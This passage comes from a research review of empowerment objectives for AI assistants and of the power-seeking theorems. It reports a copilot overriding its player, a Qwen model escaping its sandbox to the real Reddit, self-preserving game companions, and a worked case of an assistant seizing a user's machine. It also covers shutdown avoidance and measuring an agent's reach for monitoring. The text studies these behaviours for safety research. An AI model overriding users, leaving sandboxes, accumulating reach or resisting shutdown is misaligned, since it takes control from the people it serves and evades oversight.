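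The copilot in Lunar Lander comes closest to a warning sign, because it tended to override the player and hover when the empowerment bonus was too large. This was bad for the player, but it didn't increase the copilot's reach. The copilot used more of the control it already shared with the player and gained no new controls.

### Robots that give way

The navigation experiments do provide some evidence of assistants holding back. The robot of van der Heiden and colleagues has a destination of its own and must cross a space where five simulated people are walking to theirs. These people are the users here, in the sense that the robot's reward depends on their empowerment, although none of them has asked for help. At each step the reward is

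R = (1 − β) · I + β · R_task, with β = 0.25.

R_task is 1 for arriving and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone. The empowerment term, I, estimates how much each person's next movement influences their immediate surroundings. A neural network infers how the person moved from maps of those surroundings before and after a step. Each map is centred on the person and shows their neighbours' positions and speeds. The more accurate the inference, the higher the estimate. A robot standing in someone's way lowers it. Empowerment has three times the weight of the task reward, but the two terms use different units, so the weights don't show which one mattered more.

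The main comparison was with SARL, a strong existing navigation method with no empowerment term. The researchers also tested a robot that the pedestrians could not see and therefore did not react to.

| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | Pedestrians' travel time (s) | Distance kept from people (m) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With empowerment reward | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
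| Invisible to pedestrians | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

When the robot was trained with the empowerment reward, people reached their destinations as quickly as they did when they couldn't see any robot. The robot took about 0.3 seconds longer than one using SARL, and both reached their goal in 99% of 500 tests. The empowerment robot also moved more smoothly, with less abrupt changes in acceleration.

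In one example, the empowerment robot stopped to let three people pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five pedestrians had also arrived. The SARL robot overtook two people, forced another to change course and arrived after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five pedestrians had arrived. The pedestrians had 1.3 seconds longer in the first case, which partly explains why more of them had arrived, so the average travel times are better evidence.

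Thirty people then steered one of the pedestrians in a simulator and rated the robots' social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot scored highest, and the ratings differed significantly between robots (p < 0.01). According to the paper, every participant rated all three robots, but the reported degrees of freedom would fit three separate groups of ten, so the exact design is a little uncertain.

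The robot gave up right of way and a fraction of a second. That is real restraint, but giving up something lasting, such as access to a room or control of a lift, would be a much harder test. The paper also argues that a robot maximizing its own empowerment would push people away. None of the robots in the comparison maximized its own empowerment, so the results show the effect of adding the pedestrians' empowerment but not of adding the robot's own.

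Baddam and colleagues, from Honda Research Institute USA and Virginia Tech, use empowerment to evaluate robot navigation policies, however those policies were trained. Common measures include how close the robot comes to people, whether it collides with them and how long it takes to arrive. The researchers argue that these don't capture a person's ability to decide where to go next. They instead measure the person's empowerment one step ahead, with a map of the person's surroundings as the outcome. In simulations, this measure matched intuitive judgements of considerate behaviour and differed significantly between navigation policies.

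This score can be used to compare robots that never received an empowerment reward. It is less useful as an independent check on robots that did, since they would be trained on nearly the same quantity used to grade them. It also covers only the pedestrians, so a considerate robot and a robot with very few abilities could get the same score.

The coding assistant that stops early also shows restraint, but its training examples all end where it should stop. No one tested whether it would decline a chance to gain access.

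### Companions that protect themselves

In the dungeon game built by Guckelsberger and colleagues, a player explores rooms and corridors with a computer-controlled companion while enemies shoot at both of them. On each turn, the companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 · 𝔈(player) + 0.3 · 𝔈(transfer) + 0.2 · 𝔈(companion)

where each 𝔈 looks two moves ahead. The first term is the player's empowerment and the last is the companion's own. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player can perceive. It is there to keep the companion in a position where it can still affect the player's situation. The researchers found the weights by experimentation.

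The companion's objective includes its own empowerment because a dead companion can't help anyone. Its three duties are to keep the player in the game, support the player, and stay alive and able to act. Death needs no separate penalty because a dead companion has no options and therefore zero empowerment.

The researchers tested the formula in a handful of scenarios designed for these duties:

- When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, whatever the other two weights were, as long as the player's empowerment had some weight.
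- When the player walked down a narrow corridor, the companion followed only if transfer empowerment had a weight of at least 0.3. A corridor leaves few directions to move in, so its own empowerment alone would have kept it in the middle of the room.
- When enemies threatened both of them, the companion first escaped and let the player take a hit, then killed the player's attacker. If that hit would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself.

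Under the original formula, the companion also sometimes fled from the player. It modelled the player as equally likely to take any action, including shooting it, so standing in the player's line of fire lowered its expected empowerment. To fix this, the researchers removed from its calculations any player action likely to reduce its empowerment to zero, which made it assume that the player would not kill it. They consider this kind of coordination strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

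The companion protected itself because of a term the designers included, so its behavior isn't evidence that an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment would do the same. It does show that the term can produce self-protection even with the lowest weight of the three. The companion also couldn't collect anything. The researchers list health packs, ammunition and door openers as future additions, and with those the companion might have competed with the player for supplies.

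The evidence that these companions help is also weak. A master's thesis from Aalto University advised by Guckelsberger, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested the method in 39,240 runs on 120 maps with varying rules, using a game-playing program as the player. Supportive behaviour did not emerge. The settings meant to produce an opponent worked better, and with them the player scored fewer points than with a character that acted at random. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) had used such settings to design enemies, which maximize their own empowerment and minimize the player's. So an agent that gives high weight to its own empowerment may help or harm the player, depending on whether it also maximizes or minimizes the player's empowerment.

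### A replacement for the Three Laws

Salge and Polani apply similar ideas to robots in general. They start from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws, under which a robot must, in order of priority, avoid harming people or letting them come to harm, obey orders, and protect itself. Such rules are hard to program because a robot would first have to understand words like "harm". Salge and Polani suggest three quantities that could do a similar job. Human empowerment corresponds roughly to the first law, transfer empowerment to the second, and the robot's own empowerment to the third.

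Here transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, the opposite direction to the game companion's. Salge and Polani prefer this direction because if one agent fully controls a shared part of the world, the other has no control over it. Rewarding a robot for its influence on a person gives it a reason to take control away from them, while rewarding it for the person's influence on the robot encourages it to respond predictably, so that the person can learn to direct it with gestures.

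In one simulation, a safety mechanism stops the robot whenever a person comes within a set distance. At the edge of this zone, transfer empowerment rises because the person can stop the robot or let it run by moving closer or further away. The robot's own empowerment falls there and is zero inside the zone. A robot rewarded only for its own empowerment would therefore stay away from people, while the transfer term would draw it back to where people can control it.

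Salge and Polani do not settle on weights for the three terms. They consider maximizing human empowerment first and using the other terms only to break ties, but some small gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, so the other terms would hardly ever count. A weighted sum avoids this but makes the trade-off arbitrary. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between giving one person a scratch and allowing every robot on Earth to be destroyed. A strict reading of the Three Laws requires letting the robots be destroyed, even though people would lose all future help and protection from them.

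They suggest solving this with a longer horizon, conjecturing that a robot maximizing human empowerment far enough ahead would keep itself working and respond to people without any separate reward for doing so, because both help people in the long run. Their simulations use a horizon of only a few steps, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, leaving the assistant's own empowerment out of the reward, as Du and colleagues did, does not remove the incentive for self-preservation.

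### Measuring a language model's reach

Testing this in a realistic setting requires a way to measure the empowerment of an assistant that works through text, such as one that browses websites or calls software tools. Counting attainable states doesn't work there, because a page can describe the same situation in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method for this called EELMA.

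EELMA estimates an agent's effective empowerment from logs of what the agent saw and did, without information about goals or rewards. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and is trained to give similar lists to different descriptions of the same situation. EELMA then applies the contrastive method of Myers and colleagues to these lists, with the agent's own actions in place of the user's, and averages the result over the log. Values for single actions show where in a log the agent's influence jumped.

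The researchers first tested their method, EELMA, on a text version of a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs on three rods, where they could calculate the right answer. The estimates ranked situations in nearly the correct order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 would be perfect). They also stayed accurate when the researchers reworded the descriptions. In the reworded grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

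The experiment most relevant to reach involved a shop's administration website. The researchers removed the automatic login, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Without memory it failed, as did the smaller GPT-4o mini. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, a highly significant difference. (True mutual information cannot be negative; the approximation produces the values below zero.) Most of the signal came from the password, and the difference between valid and invalid usernames was not significant.

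So EELMA detected a real increase in access without being given the information that passwords matter. However, the agent had to log in to do its assigned tasks, so the login does not show that it was seeking power.

On tasks in a sandboxed copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B left the sandbox in 40% of its runs and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. It did badly on the tasks, yet its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of more successful models. Song and colleagues treat this as an error because they want empowerment to indicate ability. The estimate could still be useful for monitoring an assistant's reach, since an agent that has left its sandbox should get a high reading.

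Other high empowerment scores are misleading. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models had higher empowerment scores because they invented many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. The error messages varied with the model's actions, so they counted as influence. In a related test on airline bookings, where the models did better, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74.

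The method has two more limitations as a measure of the assistant's reach. It measures effective empowerment, so an agent that obtains an administrator's password and never uses it may get a low score. It also does not capture influence over what other people believe or decide, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that persuades its user to grant it more access could extend its reach considerably before the estimate changed.

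### What a direct test would need

The agents in the login experiment were ordinary language models following instructions. A direct test would train an assistant to maximize its user's empowerment and place it in an environment where it could gain something the user's tasks don't require, such as an administrator's password. The test would also need at least two comparison assistants in the same environment, one trained to complete the tasks and one with no additional training. Otherwise nobody could tell whether an assistant took the password because of the empowerment objective or because language models tend to try things.

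Researchers could then apply EELMA to the same logs twice, once with the assistant's actions and once with the user's. To detect access that the assistant holds but doesn't use, they could record its permissions at the end of each run and give them to a second agent told to use them as widely as possible. That agent's empowerment would roughly indicate what the assistant could have done. Excluding failed tool calls would reduce the problem with error messages.

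The user's measured empowerment affects how to interpret the assistant's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) says in a footnote that it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human empowerment grows along with the robot's power. If the assistant took the password and the user's empowerment rose too, the researchers would still have to check whether the user could take the password back.

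## How a wider reach for the assistant can raise the user's empowerment

An assistant that carries out instructions can only do for its user what it is able to do itself. An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment may therefore have a reason to extend its own reach, even though the reward contains no term for the assistant's power. This argument follows from how much information can pass from the user through the assistant to the world, and it doesn't depend on the general theorems about power-seeking.

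### The smaller of two numbers

Suppose the user can give *m* commands that the assistant can tell apart, and the assistant always obeys. The assistant can bring about *n* different outcomes, each with certainty, and the user has no other way of affecting the outcome. Write C for the command and O for the outcome. The information that one carries about the other cannot exceed the uncertainty in either:

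I(C; O) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ *m*  and  I(C; O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ *n*

An obedient assistant can attain the lower of these two limits by tying each command to a different outcome until it runs out of commands or outcomes. The user's one-step empowerment through the assistant is therefore

𝔈(user) = log₂ min(*m*, *n*).

Here log₂ *n* is the assistant's own one-step empowerment, which measures its reach, and log₂ *m* is the user's command capacity. While *n* is smaller than *m*, some commands duplicate others, and each outcome the assistant learns to produce gives the user something new to ask for. Once *n* equals *m*, more reach does not raise the user's empowerment, because the user has no spare command to request another outcome.

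As an invented example, take *m* = 8 and *n* = 4, so the user has 2 bits of empowerment. A nearby tool would raise *n* to 16. With the tool, the user would have 3 bits, not 4, because they still have only eight commands. While fetching the tool, the assistant ignores commands, so the user has 0 bits. The assistant adds up the user's empowerment over 10 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| What the assistant does | User's bits per step | Discounted total |
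|---|---|---|
| Serves at once, without the tool | 2 throughout | 13.0 |
| Fetches the tool in one step | 0, then 3 for nine steps | 16.5 |
| Fetches the tool in two steps | 0 for two steps, then 3 for eight | 13.8 |
| Fetches the tool in three steps | 0 for three steps, then 3 for seven | 11.4 |

Fetching is worthwhile if the trip takes one or two steps, but not if it takes three. An assistant that values only the present step never goes, because staying yields 2 bits now and going yields none.

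A longer horizon makes longer trips worthwhile. With the same discount factor, a one-step trip becomes worthwhile when the assistant looks at least 4 steps ahead, a two-step trip at 9 steps and a three-step trip at 16. With an infinite horizon, a trip of *d* steps is worthwhile whenever γ^*d* is greater than the user's bits without the tool divided by their bits with it, here 2/3. At γ = 0.5 no trip is worthwhile. At γ = 0.9 the assistant will make trips of up to 3 steps, and at γ = 0.99 up to 40, during which the user gets no help. Designers often set γ to make training work well, and may not notice that it also determines how long a trip the assistant will make.

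Horizons have so far been fairly short, partly because empowerment takes a lot of computation. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) names this as a drawback, especially over long horizons. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, earlier work on assistive interfaces considered only one time step. Its own method sums over time, so it could favour a trip to fetch a tool.

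Command capacity matters just as much. If the user had 16 commands, the tool would give them 4 bits, and even the three-step trip would be worth it, at 15.2. If they had only four commands, the tool would add nothing and every trip would be a loss. The user's command capacity therefore limits how much reach is worth acquiring, but this limit is low only for an interface like a panel of buttons. Even with eight buttons, two presses in a row make 64 different commands. A 20-character message using only letters and spaces could carry up to 95 bits. Most such messages are gibberish, but the meaningful ones probably outnumber the things an assistant can do. If an assistant takes written instructions, its reach is therefore likely to be what limits the user's empowerment, and the formula rewards extending it.

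### A key for the user, a house for the agent

One small experiment shows an assistant acquiring a tool on its user's behalf. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) put a robot and a simulated human in a grid with a locked door that the human could not open. The human wanted to reach a square beyond the door, but the robot did not know this. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

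The robot's reward was not channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by how well they can attain each of many possible goals, which in this grid were all the open cells:

W = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*)²

where *p*(*g*) is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person attains goal *g* if they try. Squaring gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. Someone who can choose among *k* goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ *k* bits, as with empowerment. The discount factor was 0.99, so a trip to the key cost little.

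The result supports the derivation, since the robot got the key because of what the key did for someone else. The key opened only one door, so the result doesn't show what the robot would do with a tool that has more uses. The robot also couldn't give the key to a human who could use it, which would have given the human more options without leaving the robot in control of the door.

For comparison, in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game with resources to gather and enemies to fight. One part of the system learns skills that lead to recognizably different results, and estimates empowerment in a state by how many of these skills the agent can carry out from there. Another part learns to move to states where the estimate is high. Early in training the agents made and used tools, and they built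 houses at night, when enemies appear.

Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, so that the agent would not seek fine control over its own health, including the ability to lower it. This makes the gathering less surprising, since supplies help an agent change its inventory. Shelter affects the inventory less directly, but building it fits the older prediction that empowerment-maximizing agents will try to survive. The game also had no user whose limited commands would cap the number of useful outcomes, so every additional outcome counted for the agent. By contrast, an assistant whose user has only eight buttons gains nothing from being able to produce a ninth outcome.

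### Commands that the user cannot use

The formula measures how many outcomes the user can select, but not whether they know how to select the one they want. Suppose eight unmarked buttons produce eight outcomes, one each. There are 40,320 ways to connect them, and each gives the user 3 bits of empowerment. An assistant could rewire the panel so that no button did what it used to, without losing any reward.

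Effective empowerment doesn't solve this problem, and can make it worse. A user who presses buttons at random because they are lost sends 3 bits per press. A user who knows the panel well and usually wants the same thing sends fewer. The assistant may then score higher with the confused user. (If the new wiring stays put, the user can learn it by trial and error, but the score at each step doesn't depend on whether they have.)

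Heitzig and Potham's measure does respond to scrambling, because it uses a model of how the person behaves when pursuing a goal. Someone who doesn't know which button does what will often miss the goal, so *p*(*g*) falls. In their analysis, the robot generally gains by labelling its buttons, a simple kind of binding commitment, as long as it expects the person to be rational enough to use the labels.

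Even with labels, a long menu can be hard to use. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Heitzig and Potham published in 2026, contains a result on how many options an assistant should offer to a Boltzmann-rational person. If *k* buttons lead to *k* different goals, the person presses the right one with probability

*p* = e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. More buttons mean more goals but also more mistakes, and with the squared measure the person's power is greatest at about *k* = e^β − 1. For β = 2 that is roughly six buttons. Their power is about 1.02 bits with four buttons, 1.09 with six, 1.08 with eight and only 0.80 with sixteen. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as it could.

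This measure removes much of the incentive to fetch the tool. Going from four buttons to eight raises the user's score by 0.06 bits instead of a whole bit. Over the same 10 steps, serving at once yields about 6.6 and a one-step trip about 5.9, so the assistant stays where it is. With a more accurate user, the trip would again yield more than serving at once. How far the assistant goes to extend its reach can therefore depend on how error-prone its designers assume people are.

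### Learning an interface from the people who use it

When command capacity is the limit, an assistant can help more by making its commands easier to use than by acquiring tools. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) studies this for interfaces that turn a raw signal, such as a hand gesture or an eye movement, into an action. The interface starts with no information about what the signals mean or what the user is trying to do, and it gets no feedback on whether its actions were right.

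They begin with a scrambled keyboard, which lets a typist produce the same letters as a normal one but is much harder to use. Their key assumption is that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. Writing *x* for the command, and *s* and *s*′ for the states before and after it, they train the interface to maximize

I(*s*; *x*) + I(*x*; *s*′ | *s*) = I(*x*; (*s*, *s*′)) = H(*x*) − H(*x* | *s*, *s*′).

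The first term on the left is high when the user responds consistently to each situation but uses a wide range of commands overall. Consistency alone would not make it high, because a user who gives up and always sends the same signal is perfectly consistent. The second term is the user's effective empowerment one step ahead.

The sum penalizes confusion less than this reasoning suggests. Noise in the user's commands in a given situation, H(*x* | *s*), lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels. If a keyboard is scrambled but works perfectly, anyone who sees the text before and after a keystroke can tell which key the typist pressed. The score is then H(*x*), and a person hitting keys at random scores higher than one typing English. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the objective favours intuitive interfaces in practice.

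Reddy and colleagues first applied their score to over 540,000 time steps of data from four earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. In four of five settings, higher scores were associated with better performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In every setting, people performed best with the interface that had the highest average score.

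One set of Lunar Lander data initially gave the opposite result, with higher empowerment scores accompanying worse play. An assistant in that study kept the craft from crashing by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands had little effect on the next state. But a player who hasn't crashed can still influence where the craft ends up. When the researchers compared each command with the state at the end of the episode, up to 1,000 steps later, higher scores accompanied better play.

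They found the right interval by checking against the true rewards, which such an interface is not supposed to have. They say the main limit on how generally the method applies is that it requires knowing in advance how far ahead users want to have influence. Looking only one step ahead undervalues an assistant that prevents a disaster, but looking far ahead can justify overruling the user now for the sake of their influence later, a trade the user may not agree with.

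Twelve people then used an interface that learned from them directly. They moved a cursor to targets with a mouse, and the interface rotated the mouse's direction by a hidden angle. After every 10 attempts, up to a total of 300, the interface chose a new angle to try to raise the score. In under 30 minutes, people performed much better than they did with random angles, and the score tracked their performance closely (a rank correlation of 0.87).

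It mostly settled on angles close to 0 or 180 degrees. At 0 the mouse works normally, and at 180 everything is reversed, which people find fairly easy to correct for. One participant reported that angles near 90 or 270 degrees were harder. The objective seems to have favored interfaces that people could learn, whether or not they would have chosen them. The objective may have worked despite the cancellation because confused users sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have the same effect.

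Participants noticed the system improving over time, rating this 5.83 out of 7, compared with 3.33 for the random angles (p < 0.01). Their sense of control rose from 4.08 to 4.92, but the difference was not statistically significant. Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander study had a similar outcome. The study also had only twelve participants, and random angles are an easy comparison to beat.

In a last test, the study's first author played Lunar Lander by moving their fingers in front of a webcam. After 200 episodes, they usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The learned interface could not fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine, but the player found a way to fly with it. This shows that the method can work for a less obvious set of commands, at least with one expert and an interface that had only eight adjustable numbers.

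These interfaces gave the user more control by making the machine's existing reach easier to use. The machine gained no new capability, and none of the interfaces could acquire anything.

### When the assistant gains more than the user

In the tool example, the assistant's reach rises from 2 bits to 4 while the user's empowerment rises from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham (2026) call this kind of result inadvertent power-seeking. Their example is a robot that does research and tells a person what it finds. If the person can't understand some of the findings, only the robot can use them directly, and it may gain more power than the person does.

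They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis or an experiment. But it fits their objective, which combines the power of all the humans involved and has no term for the robot's power, so it does not penalize a widening gap between the two.

Heitzig and Potham accept that their approach might increase the inequality of power between individual people and AI systems. They doubt that this is necessarily a harm, and point out that it happens only where total human power, by their measure, goes up. If the assistant obeys, a person with 3 bits of power and a stronger assistant can do more than a person with 2 bits and a weaker one.

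The weak point in this defence is the condition that the assistant obeys. The user has the third bit only while the assistant is present and carries out commands, whereas the assistant's 4 bits don't depend on the user at all. If a fault changes the assistant's behaviour, or someone else takes control of it, everything it has acquired becomes available for other purposes. The user, who had been better off with the stronger assistant, may then be much worse off.

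An appendix to the 2026 paper proposes a way to account for this. The robot's calculation would include a small chance, at every step, that it becomes permanently corrupted. From then on, human power would count negatively, as if the robot had begun to minimize it. Any reach that a corrupted robot could use against people would therefore lower the score even before corruption occurred. The proposal is untested, and its effect would depend on how likely the designers assume corruption to be.

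### When the assistant's reach competes with the user's

The tool in the example belonged to nobody, so the user lost only some time while the assistant fetched it. Suppose the assistant could take over a machine that the user operates, with 16 settings that give the user 4 bits of empowerment. After the takeover, the user could only choose among eight commands to the assistant, which would leave them with 3 bits, so an assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment will leave the machine alone.

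If the user knows how to work only two of the settings, they have 1 bit of empowerment, and the takeover raises this to 3. The assistant acquires the same thing in both cases, but the takeover raises the user's empowerment only if they can do more by commanding the assistant than by using the machine themselves. Teaching this user all 16 settings would raise their empowerment further, to 4 bits, without the assistant taking anything. But teaching takes time, so a short horizon favours the takeover.

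A term for the assistant's own empowerment can reverse the decision. Guckelsberger and colleagues' game companion gives the user's empowerment a weight of 0.5 and its own a weight of 0.2. With these weights, and without the third term in their formula, taking the machine from the skilled user lowers the user's term by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and raises the assistant's by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The assistant therefore takes the machine, even though the user's empowerment has more than twice the weight. In the adversarial version from *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, where the agent minimizes the player's empowerment, the player's loss counts as a further gain.

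Without such a term, an assistant can still take the machine from the skilled user if its reward doesn't fall as a result. Under effective empowerment, taking a machine that the user never touched while the assistant was learning appears not to reduce the user's empowerment. Maximized empowerment would include the unused machine, but it would not change if the assistant scrambled the eight commands that replaced the machine.

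The user's empowerment can also be the same whether or not the assistant extends its reach. This happens when the user can already get as many outcomes as they have commands, and the assistant's extra reach takes nothing from them. An objective based only on the user's empowerment then gives the assistant no reason either to extend its reach or to refrain from doing so, and a small side benefit, such as a spare tool in case the first one breaks, would be enough to favour extending it.

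## Whether general results on power-seeking apply to these assistants

Whether an assistant fetches a tool or takes over a machine depends on details such as how many commands its user can give. Researchers have developed a separate body of theory about power-seeking that is meant to hold regardless of such details. An agent seeks power when it chooses actions because they preserve or expand its own later options. The theory's central claim is that seeking power is the best strategy for most goals. If that claim covered assistants trained to empower a human, there would be no need to analyse each case separately.

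### Counting the goals that favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed the first formal theory of this kind. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with Pac-Man, the video game character. A ghost kills him if he goes left, but if he goes right, he can end the game at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, in an unknown order.

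| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Each ending is best in two of the six orderings, and two of the endings lie to the right, so going right is best in four orderings, or two thirds. This is true whatever the numbers are, as long as they differ.

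The theorems extend this count to larger environments. They compare actions across every way of reassigning any reward function's values among the states. One action may leave open a set of options that contains a copy of another action's options, with the same pattern but different states. Under some further conditions on the environment, the action with more options is then strictly better in at least as many reassignments as the action with fewer. This is what "most reward functions" means here. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, only where it can end up matters. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions make it best for such an agent to avoid shutdown.

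Turner and colleagues also define a measure they call POWER, which averages how well an agent could do from a state over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from *s*. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead Pac-Man has a POWER of 1/2. A Pac-Man who can still choose between the two fruits has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

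An agent can also have more POWER than its goal calls for. In another of their examples, one path leads to a place with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a place with 2/3, but the path to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

These theorems assume an agent that behaves optimally and can observe everything relevant, which real agents rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure has settings, such as its reward function. It is retargetable if, whenever a setting makes it choose the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging that setting can make it choose the larger set. If *n* such rearrangements always exist, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. For a Pac-Man who maximizes points,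 *n* is 2, because if he would choose to die, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes him choose that fruit instead.

The result covers some very crude procedures. A rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6, and which walks into the ghost only when the number is 1, survives under five of its six settings. A rule that picks an ending at random survives two times in three whatever its settings, and it counts as tending to seek power even though it has no goal. A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

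Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. They consider five opening actions. A procedure that takes the action with the highest reward chooses something other than "down" under at least four times as many rearrangements as it chooses "down". For agents that learn the game by reinforcement learning, nobody can list the outcome of every setting, but the theorem requires only that retargeting be possible. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful.

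### The user's empowerment is a single goal

An empowering assistant's goal is the user's empowerment, not a goal picked at random from all possible goals. The ordering this goal produces may belong to the two thirds or to the remaining third.

Suppose an assistant can take a key or leave it on its hook. With the key, it can open one door for the user or lock the user in. The invented figures below show the empowerment of two different users in each case.

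| Where the key ends up | User who can't work the locks | User who can |
|---|---|---|
| On its hook | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| With the assistant, which opens one door | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| With the assistant, which locks the user in | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In both columns, four of the six ways of ordering the numbers favour taking the key, but the assistant should take it only for the user who can't work the locks. The theorem gives the same two thirds for both users, so it doesn't establish whether an empowering assistant will seek power. Some of the orderings couldn't describe anyone's empowerment, such as the ones in which the user has the most options when locked in.

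Retargetability doesn't close this gap. A training method that can turn almost any reward into behaviour may well be retargetable, but an empowering assistant comes from one reward that its designers chose on purpose. They may get that reward slightly wrong, as with the variance proxy, but the error pushes the assistant in a particular direction, and we can't predict that direction by counting all possible rewards.

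Turner and colleagues also assume that each state has a fixed reward, whereas the user's empowerment depends on the assistant's policy as well as the state. When the assistant holds the key, the user might have 3 bits of empowerment or 1, depending on what the assistant would do with the key.

To settle the question for a given environment, a researcher would have to find the states in which the assistant has more options and calculate the user's empowerment in each, assuming the policy the assistant would actually follow. If the user's empowerment is higher in those states, the researcher would then check how much the user loses while the assistant reaches them, including during any steps without help, at the discount factor the designers chose. The researcher would also need to test whether training finds such a plan, since an assistant that never discovers the key can't take it. It would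 be useful to calculate how the user would fare if they held the key instead.

Turner and colleagues treat human empowerment as a separate case. They cite Guckelsberger and colleagues' game companions and Du and colleagues' assistants as evidence that maximizing human empowerment produces helpful behaviour. They also write that nobody yet formally understands when POWER-seeking takes power from others.

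They also warn against equating empowerment with POWER. In one of their environments, an agent's empowerment keeps alternating between horizons with even and odd numbers of steps. In another, two starting points have equal empowerment at every horizon, but the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently from only one of them. POWER measures that extra freedom. An assistant that raises its user's empowerment could therefore leave the user with less control over the route they take.

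### Two philosophers on what the theorems show

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the use of these theorems as evidence that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity, though he does not dispute the proofs. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. To support the catastrophic conclusion, someone would have to show that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower everyone. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

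Thorstad raises five objections to the theorems. The most important for empowering assistants is that the theorems don't account for designers choosing the agent's reward. Counting every possible reassignment of rewards is little help in predicting what an agent with a chosen reward will do. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the values of these acts favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

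He also poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If the defenders reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize these states as much alike and treat them as one, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour. If they accept that agents would go in, designers have an easy substitute for an off switch.

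Thorstad concedes that designers may find it hard to choose the right reward function, but he wants to see an argument for this. He also allows that better theorems or less formal arguments could still support the worry about power-seeking.

Dreamland's size doesn't matter to an assistant rewarded only for its user's empowerment. The assistant can't help anyone from inside, so it would go in only if its absence didn't reduce the user's empowerment. This supports Thorstad's view that counting the agent's own options can mislead. But another of his objections, that the theorems assume agents without moral understanding or motivation, is weaker here. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people and the rule of law. A reward based only on one person's options includes neither concern, though an assistant built on a language model might have acquired such values in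 earlier training.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that Thorstad attacks. He models an agent as making a series of choices that end in some outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and something more, an agent with such a utility function is more likely than not to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, any agent that cares which outcome occurs will take it.

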